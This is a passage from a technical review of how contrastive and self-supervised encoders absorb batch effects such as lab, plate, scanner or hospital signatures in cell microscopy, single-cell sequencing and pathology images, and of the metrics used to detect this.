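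3. It computes the loss again with the shifted embeddings. Because the anchor has length 1, this simply means subtracting ε from the positive's similarity *s*⁺ and adding ε to each negative's similarity *s*ᵢ:

$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

4. Training minimises the average of the original and the modified loss.

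In the earlier example with a temperature of 0.1, a positive at similarity 0.8 and 510 negatives at 0, the loss was 0.16. With ε = 0.1, the modified loss is 0.82. The encoder must separate the positive from every negative by an extra 0.2 to get the same loss. If colour no longer separates them well enough, capturing shape can help. Computing the modified loss takes two extra lines of code and almost no extra time.

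On Trifeature, the method improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On STL-digits, it improved object readout only slightly, without harming digit readout. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet also rose only slightly, from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on ε.

Robinson and colleagues also tested lung scans from 9,180 people in a study run at several medical centres. A linear model could explain 0.615 of the variance in a measure of lung function, up from 0.566, but some other outcomes did not improve significantly. These tests concerned disease and did not measure whether the embedding contained less information about the centre.

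The method cannot target batch effects, because it does not identify which feature it weakens. Robinson and colleagues also state that it is unsuited to removing pixel-level shortcuts, because it acts on embeddings. Sensor noise and small differences in focus are shortcuts of this kind.

Wu and colleagues' newer method replaces the contrastive loss with one that compares the variation between images with the variation between views of the same image. They tested it on simulated data in which two of 18 coordinates separated two classes and the other 16 were noise. Two views of an item had similar noise values, so an encoder could match them by the noise. In a single run, a simple classifier scored 58.0% on SimCLR's embedding and 85.3% on the new method's. In a test on blood-cell images, the new method classified 18 of 24 leukaemia patients correctly and SimCLR classified 16, a difference too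 small to support much of a conclusion.

### How closely planted features resemble batch effects

*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio embeddings, notes that the early work showed suppression by manipulating the inputs. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic. Planted features differ from batch effects in ways that mostly make suppression more likely.

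The random patches were different for every image, so they were enough to identify the positive. Plate identity cannot single out the positive when the candidates include other images from the same plate. The encoder must then tell those images apart by something else, which may be the treatment or the arrangement of the cells. The random integers were also identical in both views and had their own channels, while a weak stain mixes with the content and may be hard to recognise from a small crop. An encoder could therefore learn a real batch effect more slowly or less completely than a planted label.

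The planted features in these experiments were assigned at random, so they were unrelated to the content. Real batch effects can be worse because batches can be related to the content, as the hospitals were in the pneumonia study. An embedding that has lost the content can then still score well on data from the same source.

Suppression also occurs without planted features. Li and colleagues report that contrastive embeddings of face photographs mainly captured ethnicity and represented age and gender poorly. Colour in ordinary photographs, described above, is another case. Both are closer to real batch effects than a random integer is, but neither comes from the technical conditions of a laboratory. The planted-feature experiments make it plausible that a batch can crowd out content, especially with many batches and few candidates, but they do not show how much content is lost in a real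 screen.

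## How can one tell whether an embedding has learned the batch?

In the planted-feature experiments, the researchers added the shortcut themselves, so they knew its value in every image. With real data, researchers have only records of which plate, scanner or hospital each sample came from. The usual tests all rely on these records, so they cannot detect a technical effect that nobody recorded.

### Predicting the batch

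The simplest test is to freeze the encoder and train a small classifier to predict the batch from the embeddings. If it does much better than chance on held-out samples, the embeddings contain batch information. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) reports this test on 2,000 tissue image patches from five medical centres and five cancer types. Across ten large pathology models, logistic regression predicted the correct centre for 93% to 99% of patches, but the correct cancer type for only 69% to 83%.

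A classifier can predict the centre accurately without relying on a technical trace. If centres treat different diseases, it can infer the centre from the disease. That explains little of the accuracy here, because guessing from cancer type alone identifies the centre for only 25% of patches, no better than always naming the largest centre, even though not every centre supplied every cancer type. If patches from one slide appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier can also get the centre right by recognising the slide, without using anything the centre's slides have in common.

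Low accuracy in predicting the batch is weaker evidence than high accuracy, because a different classifier may still be able to predict it. On the same embeddings, a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the centre less accurately than logistic regression did.

The bigger problem is that batch information can be present without doing harm. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 encoders on Camelyon, which contains lymph-node images from two Dutch hospitals. Nearest-neighbour classifiers identified the hospital with 91% to 100% accuracy and told tumour from normal tissue with 93% to 99%. A tumour classifier could in principle ignore the hospital information.

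De Jong and colleagues doubt that a classifier trained on the embedding would ignore the centre, because patients differ between centres and the directions that encode the centre are unlikely to be separate from those that encode disease. When similar patches from the same centre caused a nearest-neighbour classifier to mislabel a patch, logistic regression was also more likely to mislabel it. This is weak evidence, since some patches may be hard for any classifier.

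### Nearest neighbours and the robustness index

Nearest-neighbour tests measure whether content or batch has more influence on which embeddings lie close together. For each sample, a program finds the *k* most similar embeddings and sorts them into four groups:

- SS: same class, same centre
- SO: same class, other centre
- OS: other class, same centre
- OO: other class, other centre

A neighbour of the same class from another centre (SO) must be close for some reason other than the centre, and a neighbour of another class from the same centre (OS) must be close for some reason other than the class. Neighbours that share both class and centre (SS) or neither (OO) do not help to separate the two influences.

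De Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index as a ratio. They counted all neighbours of the same class, over all samples, and divided by the number of all neighbours from the same centre, with *k* = 50:

$$R_k = \frac{SS + SO}{SS + OS}$$

PathoROB, a public benchmark for pathology models by Kömen and colleagues, uses the same name for a fraction, which Grisi and colleagues give as

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

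With 300 SO and 100 OS neighbours, the fraction is 300/400 = 0.75. The ratio also depends on the number of SS neighbours, which add to both its numerator and denominator and pull it towards 1.

| SS | SO | OS | Ratio | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 600 | 300 | 100 | 1.29 | 0.75 |
| 3,600 | 300 | 100 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 300 | 200 | 1.50 | 0.60 |

The ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the fraction exceeds 0.5, so both versions always show the same influence as stronger. But they can rank encoders differently. The encoder in the last row does better than the one above it on the ratio but worse on the fraction. Values from different papers are therefore hard to compare, especially because *k* also varies. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), for example, uses the ratio with 25 neighbours.

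The fraction also depends on the make-up of the dataset. Camelyon has two classes and two centres in equal numbers, so random embeddings would score 0.5. Another PathoROB dataset has six tissue classes from three centres, with 500 images in each combination. Each image has about 1,000 possible SO neighbours and 2,500 possible OS neighbours, so random embeddings would score about 0.29.

Grisi and colleagues criticise the fraction for ignoring how far away the neighbours are, giving one figure for the whole dataset, and leaving out samples with no SO or OS neighbour among the nearest *k*. PathoROB sets *k* to suit tissue-class recognition, which gave *k* = 11 on Camelyon. With that value, only 10% to 46% of the images counted towards the fraction, depending on the encoder. The first SO or OS neighbour was typically at about rank 149.

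Their alternative gives every sample its own score. For each one, they take the average distance to its five nearest SO neighbours, *d*(SO), and to its five nearest OS neighbours, *d*(OS), and compute

$$\frac{d(OS) - d(SO)}{d(OS) + d(SO)}$$

If the distance is 0.3 to images of other tissue from the same hospital (OS) and 0.2 to images of the same tissue from other hospitals (SO), the score is 0.2. A negative score means that the OS images are closer than the SO images. On Camelyon, the median score was positive for 13 of the 20 encoders, although the hospital was easy to recognise from the embeddings of all 20. Even the best encoders had negative scores for some images.

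Despite these objections, the index ranked the encoders almost as the new score did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy in predicting the hospital gave nearly the same ranking in reverse (−0.94), because higher accuracy went with lower scores. The small differences in accuracy, within the range 91% to 100%, were therefore informative, though some agreement is expected because all three measures use nearest neighbours.

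Grisi and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict shortcut learning in later classifiers. They trained linear classifiers to recognise tissue from the frozen embeddings, while gradually strengthening the correlation between tissue class and centre in the training data. The test data came from the same centres but had no such correlation. Encoders with higher scores lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. The robustness index predicted the loss about as well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92. This is good evidence that neighbourhoods matter for linear classifiers as well as nearest-neighbour ones.

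### Batches held out of training

Testing a classifier on new batches comes closest to how people will use it. For example, a random test set would have hidden the drop in accuracy on new RxRx1 runs.

But a classifier can lose accuracy at a new hospital because it relied on the batch, because an unfamiliar stain moved the embeddings to a region where it had no training examples, or because the patients are different. When Grisi and colleagues repeated their experiment on centres absent from the classifier's training data, the correlations between their scores and the loss of accuracy dropped to between 0.64 and 0.85, which they attribute to this mixture of causes. Their test on familiar centres isolates the shortcut better, but it cannot measure how well the classifier performs at a new laboratory.

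Stable accuracy is also ambiguous, because a new laboratory may use the same equipment as an old one. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted one encoder's embeddings of images from five Dutch centres. Images from the three centres that used the same model of scanner formed a single cloud, while images from each of the other two, which used different scanners, formed a separate cloud. Holding out one of the three centres with the same scanner would hardly test the encoder on new equipment.

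It also matters whether the batch was held out of the encoder's training or only the classifier's. A hospital may be new to the classifier even though the encoder learned from thousands of its slides. Filiot and colleagues used a stricter test, evaluating their fine-tuned encoders on centres that were not used in the fine-tuning.

The relative drop in accuracy can mislead because it ignores the accuracy expected from guessing. Grisi and colleagues give the example of two classifiers for a two-class task, one falling from 60% to 50% accuracy and the other from 95% to 79.2%. Both lose about 17% of their original accuracy. Since guessing gives 50%, the first has lost all of its advantage over guessing and the second only about a third.

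### The same specimen recorded twice

If a laboratory scans one slide on two scanners, the tissue is identical, so any difference between the two embeddings is technical. This avoids the problem with comparing slides from different hospitals, where the patients differ too.

The distance between the two embeddings means little by itself, however, because an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would get a perfect distance of zero. A retrieval test guards against this by requiring the encoder to keep different tissue apart. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports one on PLISM, a dataset of matched tissue images. The encoder must find the matching image across scanners or stains among 256 candidates, so guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time. The test holds out the scanner or stain but not the tissue,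 so it doesn't show how well the result carries over to new tissue.

Retrieval can also miss a batch effect. If all candidates come from the second scanner, and it shifts every embedding in the same direction, the right match may still be the closest. But a classifier with a fixed decision boundary could still fail on the second scanner.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* takes a more practical approach, using controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft-tissue tumours to test the performance of seven AI models. Several large pathology models maintained their performance fairly well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. However, the experiments tested the finished classifiers, which may have learned to ignore staining and scanner differences that remain in the embeddings.

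Matched data are scarce, and some kinds are impossible to collect. Scanning a slide again is easy, but comparing stains usually requires neighbouring sections of tissue, which contain slightly different cells. Standard single-cell sequencing destroys the cell, so two laboratories cannot measure the same cell.

### Scores for single-cell data

Researchers who combine single-cell datasets compare populations of cells. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* (Luecken, Büttner and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used set of scores called scIB. Some of the scores reward mixing the batches, and others reward preserving the biology, mostly as recorded in cell-type labels.

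| Score | Purpose | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| kBET | Batch mixing | Whether the batches near a cell occur in the expected proportions |
| iLISI | Batch mixing | The effective number of batches near a cell |
| Batch silhouette | Batch mixing | Whether cells of one type are closer to their own batch than to the nearest other batch |
| Graph connectivity | Batch mixing | Whether links between neighbours join all cells of one type |
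| Principal component regression | Batch mixing | How much of the variance the batch explains |
| NMI and ARI | Label conservation | How well automatic clusters match the cell types |
| Cell-type silhouette | Label conservation | Whether cell types are compact and well separated |
| cLISI | Label conservation | The effective number of cell types near a cell |

The effective number in iLISI is 1/Σ*p*², where *p* is each batch's share of the neighbours. It is 4 when four batches have equal shares, but only 1.2 when one batch supplies 90% of the neighbours and another supplies 10%. Luecken and colleagues rescale the scores and combine them into a total weighted 40% towards batch mixing and 60% towards biology.

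An embedding can mix batches well without preserving any biology. *Omics data integration in computational biology* points out that moving every cell to a single point would mix the batches perfectly. It adds that two datasets with no cell types in common should not mix at all. *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026) leaves out the regression score because an embedding of random noise gets a nearly perfect value. Noise contains no information about genes, so the batch explains none of its variance.

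The silhouette has a less obvious flaw. For a cell whose average distance is *a* to its own batch and *b* to the nearest other batch, it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the batch score is 1 − |*s*|, averaged over cells. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, show that this can hide a large batch effect. Suppose two laboratories each supply two equally large samples of one cell type. Samples from the same laboratory overlap, with *a* = *b* = 0.1, but the laboratories are 1.0 apart. Then *s* = 0 and the score is a perfect 1, because only the nearest other sample counts.

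Rautenstrauch and Ohler's replacement, BRAS, averages over all the other samples. In this example, *b* becomes 0.7 and the score drops to 0.14. The flaw also appeared in real data from an atlas of breast cells, where the old score ranked the worst embedding highest.

*A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers* has since used BRAS, among other scores, to choose a method for combining its data. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) applies BRAS and other single-cell scores to encoders for Cell Painting, a type of microscopy that stains several parts of the cell.

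### Islander and scGraph

Adding label-conservation scores stops a method from ranking first by destroying all the biology, but an embedding can still fit the labels and distort everything else. To demonstrate this, Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025), in *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, built Islander, a deliberately crude three-layer network that learns to predict each cell's type from its gene expression. The embedding is the last hidden layer, which has 16 units. They trained the network on all the cells, with the same labels later used for scoring.

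Islander got the highest overall score on all 11 cell atlases tested, which together held 3.5 million cells. On a fetal lung atlas with 144 cell types, its best run scored 0.757, while the best established methods scored 0.657. The table in Wang, Leskovec and Regev's paper shows that this advantage came from label conservation, although they write that Islander won on every score. Its combined score for batch mixing was 0.616, below the 0.666 of scVI, an established method that does not use cell-type labels.

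Islander's embedding was poor for studying biology. Fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, form a continuum of subtypes in the original analysis, but Islander split them into separate islands. It also obscured the order of developmental stages. The positions of the islands changed from run to run. Across three runs with similar total scores, the lists of the five cell types nearest to one fibroblast subtype contained 14 different types out of a possible 15. When the researchers rescored the embeddings using 14 broad cell types instead of the 144 narrow ones, Islander's total score fell to 0.523 at best, compared with 0.701 for scVI.

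Wang, Leskovec and Regev propose scGraph as an additional score. It compares the distances between cell types in the embedding with their distances within individual batches, which differences between batches do not affect.

1. For each batch separately, a program reduces the gene data by principal component analysis, a standard linear method, and finds the centre of each cell type after trimming outlying cells.
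2. It measures the distances between these centres and averages them over the batches to get a reference.
3. It measures the same distances in the embedding under test.
4. For each cell type, it correlates the two sets of distances, giving nearby types more weight. The average over cell types is the score, from −1 to 1.

On the fetal lung atlas, Islander scored −0.01, while the established methods scored between 0.33 and 0.69. Islander's highest score on any atlas was 0.36.

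scGraph has biases of its own. Its reference comes from principal component analysis, so it may favour embeddings that resemble the output of that method. It uses only the centres of cell types and therefore cannot detect distortions within a type. Nor does it measure batch mixing directly, so an embedding could keep the cell types in the right arrangement and still separate the batches.

Wang, Leskovec and Regev recommend using scGraph together with the scIB scores. They would rely more on scIB when the differences between batches are purely technical, and more on scGraph when they are partly biological. In the fetal lung atlas, the batches correspond to stages of development, so a score that rewards mixing them also rewards erasing developmental differences.

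## What has been found in cell microscopy and single-cell sequencing?

Most of the evidence on cell images comes from hand-designed measurements, classifiers and DINO-type models. It shows how strong batch effects are, but not what the contrastive loss adds to them. A few studies have trained SimCLR and other methods on the same images, and single-cell sequencing has more contrastive methods to compare.

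### Several laboratories, several microscopes

Arevalo and colleagues studied batch effects in JUMP, a public collection of Cell Painting images from twelve laboratories that covers more than 140,000 chemical and genetic perturbations. Instead of training an encoder on the images, they used measurements from CellProfiler, a program that outlines each cell and computes fixed features such as its size, shape, brightness and texture. Because CellProfiler is not trained to tell images apart, any batch effects in its output come from the images themselves.

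The researchers then applied ten correction methods, most of them developed for single-cell sequencing, in five scenarios of increasing difficulty.

| Laboratories | Microscope types | Compounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 302 | Ordinary normalisation removed most of the batch effect, and all ten methods performed similarly |
| 3 | 1 | 302 | Uncorrected profiles clustered by laboratory, and about half the methods clearly helped |
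| 3 | 1 | 82,278 | Batch effects stayed visible after every correction |
| 5 | 3 | 302 | Batch-mixing scores fell further, while biology scores hardly changed |
| 5 | 3 | 82,412 | Weakest results overall |

Harmony and Seurat RPCA ranked among the top three methods in every scenario. Harmony repeatedly groups similar profiles into clusters that contain many batches, then shifts the batches towards each other within each cluster. But even the best methods helped most in the easiest scenarios. The scenarios with many compounds were harder partly because most of those compounds had only a few replicates, while compounds in the other scenarios had 21 or more.

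The fourth scenario shows that a large batch effect need not hide the biology, though Arevalo and colleagues note that this holds only if the batch is not confounded with the treatment. In their data, every laboratory had tested the same 302 compounds. *Scalable Batch Correction for Cell Painting via Batch-Dependent Kernels and Adaptive Sampling* (Ravi, Vadvalkar and colleagues, 2026) plots JUMP's positive controls, which are compounds chosen for their strong effects. Before correction, even these compounds each formed several clusters, one for each batch or group of batches.

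### What a classifier learns from RxRx1

The RxRx1 classifier described earlier, which was less accurate on new runs than on familiar ones, learned from treatment labels with an ordinary classification loss. Sypetkowski and colleagues also trained a second classifier to predict the run from the first one's embeddings, without letting its training change the encoder. It was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Each run used a single cell type, so recognising the cell type helps, but that alone would give only about 8%.

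Encoding the run would have done little to help the encoder name the treatment, because every treatment appears in every run. Under a contrastive loss, however, encoding the run directly lowers the loss by up to ln 51. Contrastive training on RxRx1 would therefore favor encoding the run more strongly, but this experiment did not include a contrastive encoder.

Training of this kind is called weakly supervised. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* explains that the labels are easy to obtain but noisy, and may not correspond to classes that look different. An siRNA label identifies what was added to a well, whether or not the cells changed. Sypetkowski and colleagues warn that the loss rewards telling two treatments apart even when neither has a visible effect, which encourages the encoder to use spurious features. Features that identify the plate are one possibility, since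 knowing the plate narrows the choice to 277 treatments. Some of the accuracy on familiar runs could come from recognising plates from the training data.

They then tried two remedies. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to make the run hard to predict from the embedding. Adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN) rescales the network's internal values using averages over images from the same run, even when the run is new.

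| Method | Treatment, familiar runs (%) | Treatment, new runs (%) | Naming the run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 91.1 | 75.1 | 59.2 |
| Gradient reversal | 89.1 | 71.2 | 1.8 |
| AdaBN | 91.1 | 87.1 | 16.4 |
| Both | 90.2 | 86.2 | 2.3 |

Gradient reversal prevented a classifier from predicting the run from the embedding, but accuracy on new runs fell. New runs still formed separate clusters in plots of the embeddings, so the encoder had learned to remove only the differences between its training runs. AdaBN left more run information in the embedding but recovered 12 of the 16 lost accuracy points. How well a classifier can identify familiar runs from their embeddings is therefore a poor guide to how well the encoder will work on new ones.

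Accuracy on new runs also varied by cell type. It was 84.2% for HUVEC cells, which had 16 training runs, but 26.1% for U2OS cells, which had three. The number of runs explains only part of this gap. When the researchers trained on three runs of one cell type at a time, accuracy was 39.5% for HUVEC and 2.8% for U2OS.

Much of the difference between runs seems to lie in simple image statistics. Scaling each image by its own mean and standard deviation gave 75.1% accuracy on new runs, compared with 60.8% when scaling every image by those of the whole dataset. Sypetkowski and colleagues suggest that the gain also arises because the amount of empty background varies between images and distorts a common scale.

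### SimCLR and other methods on the same images

Kim, Adaloglou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervision advances morphological profiling by unlocking powerful image representations*, trained SimCLR, DINO and a masked autoencoder on the same JUMP images. In two-dimensional plots, all three models' embeddings separated by experimental run and laboratory more strongly than CellProfiler's measurements did. Numerical scores showed that batch and laboratory affected both the embeddings and the CellProfiler measurements to some extent. The contrastive loss cannot be the only cause, because neither DINO nor the masked autoencoder uses negatives.

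The largest differences between laboratories were in wells that received only DMSO, the solvent for the drugs, so they cannot be drug effects. These differences closely followed the number of cells. Kim and colleagues suspect that CellProfiler is less sensitive to cell number because it measures cells one at a time, whereas the encoders process image crops that may contain many cells or few.

They also trained 15 SimCLR models with different augmentations. Randomly changing the brightness of each colour channel helped most in matching replicates of a treatment across runs. This would be expected if brightness is a shortcut, but the experiment did not measure how much batch information remained. Random resizing made the embeddings worse, perhaps because many drugs change cell size. *Efficient Cell Painting Image Representation Learning via Cross-Well Aligned Masked Siamese Network* (2025)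 makes a related criticism of DINO, whose usual augmentations were designed for ordinary photographs.

*Cell-DINO* (Moutakanni, Couprie and colleagues, 2025) trained encoders of the same architecture with SimCLR, masked autoencoding and DINOv2, and compared how well their embeddings retain biological information. The first four rows below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (100 is perfect), on the Human Protein Atlas, a collection of images showing where proteins are in cells. The last row is accuracy on part of JUMP.

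| Task | Masked autoencoder | SimCLR | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein location, whole fields | 38.6 | 62.9 | 65.5 |
| Cell line, whole fields | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.3 |
| Protein location, single cells | 58.2 | 65.2 | 78.5 |
| Cell line, single cells | 72.7 | 79.0 | 86.4 |
| Treatment, Cell Painting | 23.7 | 25.4 | 29.4 |

The masked autoencoder kept the content that SimCLR lost in the planted-feature experiments, but here it did worst on nearly every task. These results give no evidence that contrastive training loses more content than reconstruction does on real cells. SimCLR may still suppress features, because masked autoencoders often need fine-tuning before their embeddings work well, and the test did not measure batch information. DINOv2's lead over SimCLR could come from not using negatives or from other differences between the two methods.

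Abdelmoula, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing morphological profiling with self-supervised learning through comparative insights into representation learning*, show that batch effects can be severe even without a contrastive loss. They trained DINO, DINOv2 and two masked models on about 1.77 million JUMP images from seven laboratories. They then used images from a laboratory left out of training to test how well the models could match replicates of a compound across runs. The score, mean average precision, is 100% if all the replicates rank ahead of every other compound.

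For compounds with at least six replicates, DINO scored 10.9% before batch correction and 41.6% after it, and the masked autoencoder scored 6.0% and 16.4%. Before correction, the embeddings clustered by run. CellProfiler scored only 0.8% before correction and 30.2% after it. The low first score may still be compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that CellProfiler is less sensitive to batches, because it is for raw measurements not yet on a common scale. The correction combined three methods, including Harmony, and worked well within the laboratory, but aligning data from different laboratories remained harder.

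### Neighbouring cells as a confounder

An image of one cell usually includes parts of its neighbours and some empty background. In *Representation Learning Methods for Single-Cell Microscopy are Confounded by Background Cells*, Gupta, Moses and Lu (2025) tested whether these surroundings influence the embedding, using yeast images in which the task is to recognise where in the cell a protein is. They kept the central cell and replaced its surroundings, sometimes with cells that had the protein in a different place. In three leading models, accuracy was up to 15.8% lower with these neighbours than with neighbours that had the protein in the same place as the central cell.

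This matters most for studies of differences between individual cells. If half the cells in a population have the protein in the nucleus, an encoder that mixes in information from neighbouring cells will blur the two groups, and Gupta and colleagues show that this can make estimates of their proportions less accurate. Their experiment varied the cells' surroundings, not the batch, and does not identify which training objective causes the problem. Supervised training can cause a similar problem. Gopalakrishnan, Ma and Xie (2024) found in *Grad-CAMO* that supervised models of cell images used irrelevant pixels, such as background noise.

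In a drug screen, a cell's neighbours received the same treatment as the cell itself, so using them may help. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* cites work by Moshkov and colleagues in which encoders trained on cells with their surroundings did better at retrieval than encoders trained on tightly cropped cells. They attributed this to useful context, but artefacts that correlate with the treatment within a batch could also explain it.

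To separate the two explanations, *Same Encoder* used two versions of each cell image, one with its surroundings and one with everything outside the cell set to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned three existing encoders with a contrastive loss that treated images of the same treatment as positives. Removing the surroundings cut the score for matching replicates to 33% to 51% of its original value on the HepG2 cells of RxRx1, but left it at 82% to 102% on JUMP. The paper attributes the difference partly to JUMP's randomised plate layouts and partly to how the researchers sampled JUMP images for training, which drew positives from several laboratories.

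The paper concludes that the signal in the surroundings is specific to the batch, but its results on a held-out run of RxRx1 make it more likely that much of the signal is real. On that run, the DINO-based encoder scored 0.742 at finding the right treatment among the ten nearest wells when the images included the surroundings, and 0.322 without them. If the surroundings helped only within familiar batches, removing them should have lowered the score only slightly on a new one. Sypetkowski and colleagues note that an siRNA can change the number of cells and their arrangement, and each neighbouring cell is a further example of its effect. Some of the signal may still be an artefact, but this experiment does not show how much.

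### General and specialised methods for sequencing data

*scSSL-Bench* (Ovcharenko, Barkmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 methods on nine single-cell datasets. The general methods, such as SimCLR and MoCo (a contrastive method that keeps a queue of past negatives), came from computer vision and received no batch labels. Each positive pair was two altered copies of one cell's gene counts. The alterations included setting some genes to zero, adding noise and copying values from another cell.

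The table gives scIB scores for the Immune Cell Atlas, rescaled so that the worst method on this dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1 on each measure.

| Method | Type | Biology | Batch mixing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | General contrastive | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.635 |
| MoCo | General contrastive | 0.404 | 0.882 | 0.595 |
| CLEAR | Contrastive, for single cells | 0.775 | 0.327 | 0.596 |
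| CLAIRE | Contrastive, for single cells | 0.548 | 0.527 | 0.539 |
| scVI | Autoencoder, for single cells | 0.862 | 0.593 | 0.754 |
| scGPT, fine-tuned | Large pretrained model | 0.979 | 0.485 | 0.781 |
| Principal component analysis | No batch correction | 0.677 | 0.276 | 0.517 |

Ovcharenko and colleagues conclude that scVI, CLAIRE and fine-tuned scGPT are the best methods for correcting batch effects in ordinary sequencing data, and attribute this to the methods' use of batch labels in training. But the ranking varies between datasets. On pancreas cells, SimCLR had a total score of 0.721, close to CLAIRE's 0.732 and above scVI's 0.688. On a set of blood cells, SimCLR scored 0.447, slightly below principal component analysis, while CLAIRE scored 0.774.

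On the Immune Cell Atlas, the general methods SimCLR and MoCo mixed the batches better than scVI did but preserved less biology than principal component analysis. The shortcut argument predicts a different weakness. This may be because the alterations destroy much of the batch trace along with some of the biology. Copying values from a random cell, for example, often brings in values from another batch. CLEAR uses the same kinds of alterations and the InfoNCE loss, but scored far lower than SimCLR on batch mixing and higher on biology. How much batch information remains therefore depends heavily on details of the implementation, not only on the choice of a contrastive loss.

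Two further results agree with the earlier experiments on images. Lower temperatures generally gave better scores, and on one set of human immune cells, high temperatures left batch effects uncorrected. Keeping the projection head after training slightly improved batch mixing but usually lost enough biological information to lower the total score. On a mouse atlas, SimCLR's total fell from 0.625 to 0.608.

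### CLAIRE and the choice of positive pairs

*CLAIRE* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence of a batch shortcut by measuring batch mixing with kBET throughout training. On the pancreas and immune datasets, CLEAR's kBET score started low and fell further, so the batches became more separate during training. Both of CLEAR's views come from one cell, and hence from one batch, so encoding the batch lowers its loss. The shortcut argument predicts this decline, though it could also occur if training sharpened every difference between cells, biological or technical.

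CLAIRE instead builds positive pairs from different batches, so encoding the batch makes its positives harder to match.

1. A program looks for mutual nearest neighbours, pairs of cells from two batches that are each among the other's closest matches in gene expression.
2. It blends each cell *x* of a pair with a similar cell *x*′ from its own batch, giving λ*x* + (1 − λ)*x*′, with λ drawn at random between 0.5 and 1. This yields many varied positives from each pair.
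3. After two to four passes through the data, it drops the pairs whose embeddings are still dissimilar, since these probably join cells of different types. Training continues with the rest.

CLAIRE's kBET score rose throughout training, and its scores for preserving cell types did not fall from their peak.

Yan and colleagues describe a trade-off in how many pairs to use. When there are few, nearly all join cells of the same type, but they cover only part of each population, so the batches mix poorly. Adding pairs improves the mixing, but more of them join different cell types, which training then pulls together. The third step is meant to ease this trade-off by removing wrong pairs. It relies on correct pairs being in the majority and easier to learn, which may not hold when the batch effect is as large as the difference between cell types.

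In Yan and colleagues' own tests on three datasets, CLAIRE balanced the two aims better than four other contrastive methods. In a separate comparison on six datasets, it also outscored eight established methods. Ovcharenko and colleagues ranked it second overall for ordinary sequencing data, but found that it tends to overcorrect, mixing batches at the expense of biological variation.

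## What has been found in pathology slides and medical scans?

Research groups have trained large encoders on scans of the tissue slides that hospitals use to diagnose most cancers. Most of these encoders learned by self-distillation, which uses no negatives, so they provide only indirect evidence about the contrastive loss. A few contrastive encoders allow a rough comparison.

### How a slide acquires a site signature

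A laboratory soaks tissue in a fixative, usually formalin, embeds it in wax, cuts thin sections and stains them. The standard stain, H&E, combines haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue, with eosin, which colours most other structures pink. A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification and compresses the file.

Each step in preparing and scanning a slide affects the image. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, explain that laboratories differ in fixation, section thickness, staining procedure and reagent lots. Scanners differ in colour response, resolution, compression and image-processing software. An encoder receives the slide as many small square patches, all from the same section and scan.

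Even networks trained with labels can perform worse on images from a different scanner. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) used 200 breast tumours and four scanners to test how well networks find dividing cells. The average F1 score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner.

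Medical scans carry similar traces. X-ray dose and reconstruction software affect CT images, and magnetic field strength affects MRI images. The pneumonia network described earlier relied partly on such traces in chest X-rays, but it learned from labels, so it does not show what an encoder trained without labels would capture. The evidence on that question comes from pathology.

### Recognising the centre and the cancer

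De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression on the embeddings of ten large encoders could predict the medical centre more accurately than the cancer type. Their patches came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with slides from more than 140 institutions. For each available combination of five centres and five cancers, they chose ten slides and took ten patches from each. The cancers were in the breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach, so the cancer-type classifier could also succeed by recognising the organ.

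The table shows eight of the ten encoders and a small contrastive encoder. DINOv2 combines DINO's self-distillation with the objective of iBOT, a related method that also predicts hidden parts of the image.

| Encoder | Training objective | Centre (%) | Cancer type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | DINOv2 | 99.3 | 83.0 |
| Phikon | iBOT | 98.7 | 82.9 |
| UNI2-h | DINOv2 | 96.0 | 75.4 |
| Virchow2 | Modified DINOv2 | 95.7 | 78.6 |
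| UNI | DINOv2 | 95.6 | 71.3 |
| H-optimus-0 | DINOv2 | 94.8 | 76.7 |
| Prov-GigaPath | DINOv2 | 93.4 | 71.1 |
| Virchow | DINOv2 | 93.2 | 72.7 |
| SRA_MoCo_v3 | MoCo v3 (contrastive) | 69.2 | 48.6 |

SRA_MoCo_v3 captures the least information about both the centre and the cancer type. Its developers trained it on a small set of images of a single tissue, so it probably encodes less information overall. Its low score for the centre is not evidence that contrastive training protects against batch effects.

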